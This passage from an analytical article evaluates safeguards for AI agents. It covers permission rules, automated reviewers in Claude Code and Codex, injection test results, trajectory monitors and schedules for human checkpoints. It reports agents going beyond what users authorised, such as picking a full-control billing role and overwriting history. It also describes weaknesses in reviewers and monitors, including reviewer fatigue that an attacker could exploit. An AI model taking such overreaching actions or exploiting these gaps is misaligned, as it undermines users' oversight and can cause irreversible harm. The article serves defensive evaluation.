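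Stricter rules would sometimes have stopped excess actions without blocking useful work. Every attempt to read private information went beyond the user's request, so a "never" rule would have stopped only unwanted actions. Ten people chose "never" for this category and 23 chose "ask". But a "never" rule can also be too broad. A ban on spending money, for example, would block paying for a ride to the airport even when that is part of the task. Across all four categories, "never" rules blocked 31 excess actions and 11 that the task required.

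Software also has to identify which rule applies. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort tools into categories from their descriptions. Software relying on those categories would have failed to block 14% of the tools covered by a "never" rule and would have wrongly blocked 4% of the tools the rule didn't cover. Sorting is likely to be harder on a desktop, where the harness may receive only the coordinates of a click.

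Programmers tend to make the opposite mistake and write rules that allow too much. Trębacz and colleagues found a rule that always let Codex start a second copy of itself with that copy's restrictions turned off.

In the group where a model chose which requests to show people, the ten it was unsure about and showed them included all seven excess actions. Blocking all ten would have stopped all seven excess actions instead of about half, but it would also have stopped three useful ones. Eighteen scripted actions are too few to establish how good such a model is, but they show the possible benefit of letting an automated reviewer make the decision.

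### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode, whose first version Anthropic described in March 2026, takes this approach. Before each action, the harness checks whether it needs review. Reading and searching files go ahead without review because they can't change anything. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control. Actions that a narrow user rule allows go ahead too, but auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that permits any Python script. All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, go to the reviewer, which in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

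The reviewer receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. The harness removes Claude's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to allow a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, since a file or web page might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate scan checks those results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

Without the results, the reviewer can't check where the agent got its information. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or invented it. With the expense claim, the reviewer would receive the amount that the agent typed into the form but not the receipt, so it couldn't detect that the agent had copied the service fee instead of the total.

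The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent proceeds. If not, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides. The instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as sending internal data outside the organisation or disabling logs. Anything the agent chose by itself also counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing and picked a role with full control of the account. The reviewing model blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

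When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, and the run continues. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without an interface at that point, it cannot ask the user, so the process ends.

Auto mode began as a research preview for Team customers. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended running it in an isolated environment. On 14 August it became the default for Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the default on every plan. Anthropic planned to extend it to most Claude apps in the last week of October, starting with Pro, Max and Team. The test results published with the August announcement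 cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the reviewer judges emails, forms and bookings.

### False blocks and misses

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on two sets of harmful actions. One set contained 52 real cases in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The other contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send out sensitive data.

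| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 19 of every 20 false blocks, but it also lets more harmful actions through. Without it, a harmless run of 300 calls would have about 25 false blocks, and manual approval returns at 20. With both stages, it would have one or two. A harmless run would still reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls, so a job lasting several days could stop to wait for its user.

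The 17% is a rough estimate because the reviewer missed about nine of only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes harm that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might also find harder to recognise.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite their history.

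The number of blocks is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic notes that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with only 26 calls would include a block even if every action were harmless.

### Tests on attacks and flagged sessions

In August, Anthropic published two more tests alongside its experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In one, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of all the attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

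Part of that fall could reflect attacks that Anthropic had already studied. But Apollo also had a second set of attacks that it had kept secret. The improved reviewer caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of the secret set as well, its new miss rate there would be nearly 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. The reviewer may also block more harmless actions than before, because Anthropic didn't publish a new false-block rate that would rule this out.

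The other test covered flagged sessions from May and June. As noted earlier, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it was rated at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database.

These percentages cover only the sessions that the systems flagged, so they don't give the chance that any given session ends in harm. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the auto mode sessions. Of those, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged both modes equally often, auto mode would have less than half as many seriously harmful sessions. The two modes would have the same number if auto mode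 sessions were about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones.

Anthropic doesn't report how often each mode was flagged. Auto mode might get more flags if the systems flag dangerous attempts that the reviewer then blocks. Auto mode sessions may also involve more work, in which case a per-session comparison would understate the mode's safety per action. The result is encouraging, but a user can't infer from it how much safer their next session would be.

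### The Trajectory Labs injection test

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack Claude Code and Codex with prompt injections. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or theft of sensitive data.

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
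|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But these models resisted nearly every attack even without the reviewer. If the 0.09% success rate is an average over the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode could hardly have improved on that, so the test shows that recent Claude models resisted this set of attacks but provides very little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

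The test is more informative about Codex. About 137 of 720 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and about 42 (5.83%) with Auto-review, a reduction of more than two thirds. Part of the reduction is due to the sandbox, which Codex uses with Auto-review but not with full access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

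The test ran each scenario ten times, so its 720 runs cover only 72 different attacks. If those 72 scenarios were a random sample, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still work against Claude. The test also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs instead of either company's own extension, so the actual products could do better or worse.

### When the request is ambiguous

In an independent test, auto mode did far worse, missing 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported this result on 4 April, soon after auto mode appeared. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for maintaining software systems. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which items the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable.

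This is consistent with the 17% that Anthropic measured. The figures differ partly because the reviewer did not see every action. Of the 253 actions Claude took that changed something, 93 never reached the reviewer because they were edits inside the project folder. The published rates imply that about 36% of the unauthorised actions were edits of this kind, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed them. Anthropic's assumption that such edits are safe holds for source code with a saved history. It is weaker for a file that controls a running system, and weaker still for a folder of office documents with no saved earlier versions.

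Of the actions it examined, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Both rates are much worse than in Anthropic's tests. This is to be expected, because the reviewer's main weakness is judging how far the user's consent extends, and every request in this test left that unclear. Anthropic's 10,000 calls came from ordinary work, most of which involves no such uncertainty. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference to the type of work.

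How often the reviewer misses unauthorised actions depends on how clear the user's instructions are. If one unauthorised action in five followed a request as vague as those in AmPermBench, and the reviewer missed 17% of the rest, it would miss about 30% overall. AmPermBench tested an early version of the reviewer, and Anthropic has since given it more information. That may help with some of these requests, but it can't show what a user meant by "clean up the old files", so naming the folder and the date would help more.

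### Codex's automated reviewer

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April, checks an action only when the agent asks to do something the sandbox forbids. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it examined 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. At these rates, a 300-call run would send the user about 22 requests under manual approval, compared with about one request every 11 runs under Auto-review.

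Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, this one also receives the results of the agent's earlier actions and can look things up without changing them, so it could compare an amount with the receipt it came from. But it may also read text written by an attacker, which Anthropic wanted to avoid. According to OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

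Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories, including theft of secrets, but 90.2% when they also counted destructive deletions and data tampering. They regard most of the additional misses as not serious. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks acceptable actions, but people approve nearly everything, so some of those requests may have deserved a refusal.

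These figures cover coding, and OpenAI hasn't fully extended the arrangement to screen control. The user still has to approve access to an application before Codex can operate it through the screen. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer can't guarantee security and doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Testing an action before allowing it

A reviewer that reads only the command can't know what a project's own scripts will do. *Shall We Approve?* describes a command that clears old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, while in another it also deletes the source code. The study's system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and records which files changed, what the command read and whether it tried to use the network. A language model then reads a short report of these effects. If the model blocks the command, Caper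 restores the earlier state.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroys a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool, so blocking anything in that version was a mistake.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | not applicable |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
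| Caper's reviewer without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper within Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper's reviewer needed the report to distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones. Without it, the reviewer prevented much of the harm only by blocking most of the harmless tasks too. The check took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, much less time than a person needs.

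The 62.7% isn't a fair measure of Anthropic's product because the researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and another company's model as the agent, and designed the tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. The gap was smaller on the 682 tasks where harm was less well hidden, with harm in 14.8% of runs under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper.

An agent can edit a copy of a spreadsheet and show the changes, but many office actions, such as sending an email, can't be tried out first. Caper therefore blocks network access during the test. It could detect an attempt to submit the expense claim, but it couldn't show how the expense system would respond.

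### Monitoring the whole trajectory

After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that checks the agent's trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the record and lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

A monitor that can see the earlier steps could catch cases like Hossain and colleagues' report full of invoice rows, since it could trace where the rows came from. In principle, it could also detect that an allowance typed at step 400 conflicts with a policy the agent read at step 9. But OpenAI built the monitor to find broken limits and hasn't reported whether it finds such mistakes.

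There is little published evidence. OpenAI reported that the new safeguards did better in its replay of earlier incidents, but didn't give a catch rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of cases it replayed. The model also didn't always repeat its original behaviour in the replays. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were a problem.

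A false alarm can delay work longer here than in auto mode, where a wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way within seconds. A monitor that pauses the session at 11 p.m. may hold up the work until morning. If the monitor checked the run after every ten calls and raised a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, it would interrupt about 3% of harmless 300-call runs and about 26% of harmless 3,000-call runs.

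A monitor may also need several steps before a pattern becomes clear. An alert within 15 minutes, as in OpenAI's September case, is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes a day to develop, but it could come too late to stop a payment that an agent sends in the first minute.

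## How far apart can human checkpoints be?

Automated controls can't reliably spot a wrong allowance in an otherwise ordinary expense claim, so a person who knows the facts has to check the work at some point. With plausible but invented numbers, a simple formula puts these checkpoints about 35 minutes apart. That interval depends heavily on how well the person checks, and it doesn't apply to irreversible actions.

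### The square-root rule

Suppose a checkpoint takes the user *c* hours and the agent makes λ unrepaired errors per hour. Each error costs *d* hours of rework for every hour it goes unseen. A user who checks every *t* hours spends *c*/*t* hours on checks per hour of agent work. An error is equally likely to occur at any point between two checkpoints, so it goes unseen for *t*/2 hours on average, which adds λ*dt*/2. The hourly cost is therefore

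*c*/*t* + λ*dt*/2.

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, at *t* = √(2*c*/(λ*d*)).

Suppose a checkpoint takes five minutes, the agent makes one error every two hours, and each hour an error goes unnoticed adds an hour of rework. The best interval between checkpoints is then about 35 minutes, with checks and rework together taking about 17 minutes per hour of agent work. The user doesn't need to hit this interval exactly, since checking every 20 minutes or every hour would raise the total only to 20 minutes. Checking every three hours would raise it to 47.

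The rule comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), which calculates how often a long computation should save its state so that a crash doesn't force it to start again. At one installation, where jobs ran for an average of 14.7 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save, the rule called for saving every 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the rule for fifty years.

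Young assumed that the operator notices a failure at once and loses the work done since the last save. With an agent, the user notices an error only at the next checkpoint and loses the work done after it. Both losses average half an interval, so the same formula applies.

Desktop agents may need more frequent checks than the example suggests. GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes on a typical OSWorld 2.0 task and probably finishes about a third of them. If errors arrived at a constant rate, that would mean about 1.6 unrepaired errors per hour and a best interval of 19 minutes between checks, though the desktop results fit that assumption poorly. But an hour of the agent's rework may matter much less to the user than an hour of their own time. If it matters a tenth as much, the best interval in the example rises from 35 minutes to 110.

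### When the person misses errors

The formula holds only if the user catches every error at the next checkpoint. If they catch an error with probability *r* at each checkpoint, catching it takes 1/*r* checkpoints on average. The first comes an average of *t*/2 hours after the error and the rest follow every *t* hours, so the error goes unseen for an average of *t*(1/*r* − 1/2) hours. The best interval is then √(*c*/(λ*d*(1/*r* − 1/2))).

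The other numbers in the table are the same as in the illustration. The catch rates are 76% for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with their best prompt, 45% with an ordinary prompt, and 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. All of these people judged single actions, so their rates at a checkpoint could be quite different.

| Catch rate | Best interval | Checks and rework per hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|
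| 100% | 35 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 76% | 27 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 45% | 19 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 13.6% | 9 minutes | 64 minutes |

In the last row, even the best schedule loses more than an hour for every hour the agent works. A user whose checks are this poor would gain more from improving them than from changing the interval. For example, with a ten-minute review that caught 90% of errors, the loss would be 27 minutes per hour, compared with 32 for a five-minute review that caught 45%. The longer review would also interrupt the user every 44 minutes instead of every 19.

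The formula uses a fixed catch rate, but checking more often can lower that rate. At nine-minute intervals, an eight-hour run has about 51 checkpoints. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. With a 5% catch rate, the formula gives an interval of five and a half minutes, which would tire the user even more.

It also assumes that a reviewer is as likely to catch an error on the second look as on the first. But someone who misses a wrong allowance because they don't know the policy will probably miss it at every later checkpoint too.

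Checking at intervals doesn't protect against irreversible actions. An unrecoverable wrong payment costs the same whether the user discovers it after one minute or one day. Such losses add a constant to the hourly cost, so they don't change the best *t*, which is 35 minutes whether or not the agent can run the payroll. The user has to check these actions beforehand, if the expected loss justifies asking.

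### An experiment on when to check

Zhou and colleagues replaced the even spacing with a model that chooses each checkpoint separately. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants usually checked whether the result was right, looked through the history for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the later steps. They missed an error in five of the 40 trials. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

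The model gives each step its own probability of success. Once a step goes wrong, the model counts every later step as wrong until the user finds the mistake. For each possible checkpoint, it adds the time to confirm the result to the expected time to find a mistake and redo the work. The time spent telling the agent what to correct doesn't affect where the checkpoints go, because every error needs a correction no matter when the user finds it. The model starts at the last step and works backwards, so at each step it has already computed the least expected time to finish from any later point.

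Checkpoints cluster where the agent is least reliable. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a checkpoint after nearly every step when each step's success rate was 70% or lower. At 99%, it placed one only at the end. The square-root rule gives a similar interval at 99%, about 14 steps, if confirming takes ten seconds and redoing each step also takes ten seconds.

The 48 participants in the main experiment compared this schedule with a single check at the end. The simulated agent had a success rate of 87.5% per step in an eight-step shopping task, 91% in a 12-step image-editing task and 93% in a 16-step cooking game. With the intermediate checks, average completion time fell from 265 to 229 seconds. Shopping became 17% faster, the cooking game 16% and image editing 7%. Redoing work took 22% less time, and 39 participants preferred this schedule.

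The extra checks cut completion time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle. They added 4.5% when it came late, because a check at the end would have found the mistake almost as soon.

The 13.5% average probably overstates the time saved in ordinary use. It appears to cover only runs with a planted mistake, since each participant's one error-free trial was in addition to the matched pairs. At the success rates in the study, about a third of runs would have no mistake, and extra checks would only slow them down. If those checks added 20 seconds to each error-free run, the average saving would fall from 36 seconds to about 17.

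The time measure also fits long runs poorly, because about 78% of the recorded time was the agent working while the participant waited. Someone doing other work meanwhile loses little when the agent redoes a few steps, but is set back more by each interruption. The tasks were short, the agent was simulated, and the model counts only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions include money and risk, with mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

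### Early checks and uneven gaps

In longer tasks, each later check takes more time because the document or spreadsheet has grown. Luo and Ding (2026) study where to put a fixed number of reviews when an agent builds something in stages, in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*. They assume that the agent drifts further from what the user wants as it works alone. If a review takes the same time at any stage, the gaps before successive reviews should be nearly equal. If later reviews take longer, the gaps should stay the same or grow.

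The tests used language models in place of human reviewers. In one experiment, an agent built ten web pages, each in ten stages. Reading cost is the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place. A third model scored the pages' quality out of ten.

| Reviews after stages | Quality | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 7.04 | 14 |
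| 2, 5, 8 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 6.58 | 24 |

The early, widening schedule scored highest, but its lead over nearly even gaps could easily be chance. In a second experiment on 40 pieces of academic writing, all five schedules with reviews scored between 4.86 and 5.06, compared with 3.93 without reviews. The results support having some reviews and not leaving them all until late, but they provide little evidence about the exact gaps. A language model also doesn't get tired or impatient as a person would.

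A fixed schedule also doesn't adjust to how the run is going. *Cadence* (2026) tested an automated monitor that gave a coding agent advice every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Among runs in poor condition, the success rate fell from 23.9% with checks every three steps to 14.2% with checks every 15. Among healthy runs, it stayed above 88% at every interval. People can't check every three steps for long, but they can check again sooner after finding a mistake.

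### A reviewer with limited attention

The number of checks a person can do well in a day also limits how close together checkpoints can be. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that sending every action to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending only some of them. The paper measures how well software judges risk, but it simulates the tired reviewer.

Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult. A language model then scored their risk. To stop every dangerous action, it had to send nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer too. Three reviewer personas, also played by a language model, agreed only moderately. The cautious persona judged 45 of the 125 actions safe, while the pragmatic one judged 87 safe. These results show how hard the actions were for software to judge, but they don't measure how often people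 disagree.

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity. Its catch rate then drops by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%.

| Requests before fatigue | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

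Sending everything is worse because requests about harmless actions use up human attention before requests about dangerous ones arrive. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. The result also requires software that can pick out dangerous actions better than chance. If the software chose at random, each extra request would still add at least a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous action, so sending more requests would always stop more dangerous actions.

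The catch rate among Anthropic's testers declined, which supports the direction of the effect. But it started at about 17%, not 100%, so the simulated percentages can't be used to estimate real performance.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that sent 26% stopped the attack until there were about 100 routine actions.

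*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the number of review requests each reviewer handles and, when requests exceed that limit, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. If a person could do 25 careful reviews in an eight-hour day and each agent needed one every 35 minutes, that person could supervise only one agent.

### What a checkpoint should show

Developers usually review an agent's work after it has finished, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They miss details and subtle errors when they skim long runs. A useful checkpoint saves the user from reconstructing the run.

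Each checkpoint should start with what has changed since the last one, taken from the harness's records. After step 274 of the expense claim, the researcher could see each receipt beside its bank charge and the policy's account code. A list of 274 clicks would contain much of the same information but take far longer to understand.

Hossain and colleagues propose four rules for presenting an action to a reviewer. The display should quote the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state the combined effect of that action and earlier steps, and link that statement to the evidence. In their invoice example, the reviewer would see the user's restriction to summary totals above a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

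Compared with a log containing the same facts, this display reduced the median decision time from 38.6 to 33.2 seconds. Reviewers answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the display and 76.7% with the log. After statistical adjustment, their approval rate for unsafe actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the display, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either format. A long run may therefore need a diagram of where each document came from as well as a one-sentence summary.

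The summary also depends on software that traces data correctly. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. When it could block actions, malicious runs that caused an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, but each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks. The researchers suggest letting software handle clear cases and sending those with missing evidence to a person.

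A checkpoint also has to distinguish irreversible actions the agent has already taken from those still pending. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checks where intervention can still change the outcome, and warns that a refusal may arrive too late if the agent continues while a request is pending. The harness should therefore hold the action and any work that depends on it while the agent does other work.

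Open assumptions need their own list because they are easy to overlook in a finished form. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent reviews ambiguities before carrying out a plan. Before reporting, it reviews any failures, departures from the plan and limits of the result. Triggers for a review of the result include ten tool calls or five minutes of work. Because the agent does these reviews itself, it can still leave assumptions off the list if it didn't notice making them.

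Finally, the user needs a way to return to an earlier version of the work. Young's checkpoint was a saved state, but a human checkpoint may not save anything. The harness can save a copy of the files at each check and keep the expense form as a draft. If the researcher then finds a wrong total, the agent can restart from the last good version instead of correcting the total everywhere it appears.

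### A schedule for the expense claim

The expense claim from *OSWORLD 2.0* has natural stopping points that a timer would miss, such as when the agent finds the inconsistency. The following schedule is an untested proposal.

| When | What the researcher sees | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | The expenses to claim, the travel dates and the policy to follow | 2 minutes |
| When the agent finds the inconsistency | The conflicting records and a question that takes one line to answer | 1 minute |
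| After step 274, before the form | Receipts beside bank charges and account codes, new emails, missing documents | 5 minutes |
| Before submission at step 492 | Five expense lines, the allowance location beside the trip's location, required and attached images, new emails | 4 minutes |

The researcher would spend 12 minutes on the claim. The check after step 274 comes just over halfway through the run, before the agent can copy a wrong amount from the evidence into the form. The final check would show the wrong allowance location and the missing images, the two known faults in the published run. The researcher could still overlook them, but would no longer have to open every page of the form to find them.

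Most of the run needs no regular interruption. An automated reviewer can assess individual actions between human checkpoints, and the harness can check for new emails again just before it submits the claim.

### A schedule for three days

In this invented example, an agent has 72 hours to check 720 supplier invoices, which take it six minutes each. It corrects records, drafts emails about discrepancies and prepares a list of payments. The user starts it at 9 a.m. on Monday and works from nine to five.

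With a check every 35 minutes, the run would need about 125 checkpoints and more than ten hours of the user's time, much of it at night. The formula also stops working when the gap between checks is a 16-hour night. At one error every two hours, it gives eight errors that each go unseen for eight hours, which adds up to 64 hours of rework on 16 hours of work.

If each invoice depended on the ones before it, the first error would spoil everything after it, and the agent would waste an average of about 14 hours. If the invoices were independent, eight errors would spoil eight invoices, which would take 48 minutes to redo. Splitting the night's work into independent pieces therefore helps far more than waking the user for one extra check.

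| When | What the user checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | The plan, the matching rules and the actions to hold | 15 minutes |
| Monday 9:30 | All of the first five invoices | 10 minutes |
| Monday 11:00 | Unusual invoices and a few ordinary ones | 10 minutes |
| Monday 13:30 | New assumptions and corrections to records | 10 minutes |
| Monday 17:00 | Open questions, limits for the night and a saved copy | 15 minutes |
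| Tuesday 9:00 | Flagged invoices, 30 random others and held emails | 45 minutes |
| Wednesday 9:00 | The same for the past day's work | 45 minutes |
| Thursday 9:00 | Every payment and the overall total, before any money moves | 60 minutes |

The gaps between checkpoints never get shorter, which follows Luo and Ding's recommendation for cases where later reviews take longer. Early checks matter most because a wrong matching rule could affect all 720 invoices. The user spends three and a half hours in total. The agent can't send an email or make a payment without approval, and if it needs an answer during the night, it sets that invoice aside and starts another.

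The random sample tests the whole batch. If eight of the night's 160 invoices were wrong, a sample of 30 would have an 82% chance of including at least one. If the user finds an error, they should search the rest for the same mistake and go back to shorter gaps between checks. Even if all 30 are correct, about 9% of the batch could still be wrong, so the payment list needs a full check on Thursday.

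After several monthly runs, the user can adjust the schedule of checks based on the errors found. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of review, which looks for patterns across many runs, alongside checks before an action and at the end of a working period. If Wednesday's check has found nothing for months, the agent may have improved or the user may have stopped reading closely. Planting a known error, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, would help the organisation tell which is true before it drops the check.
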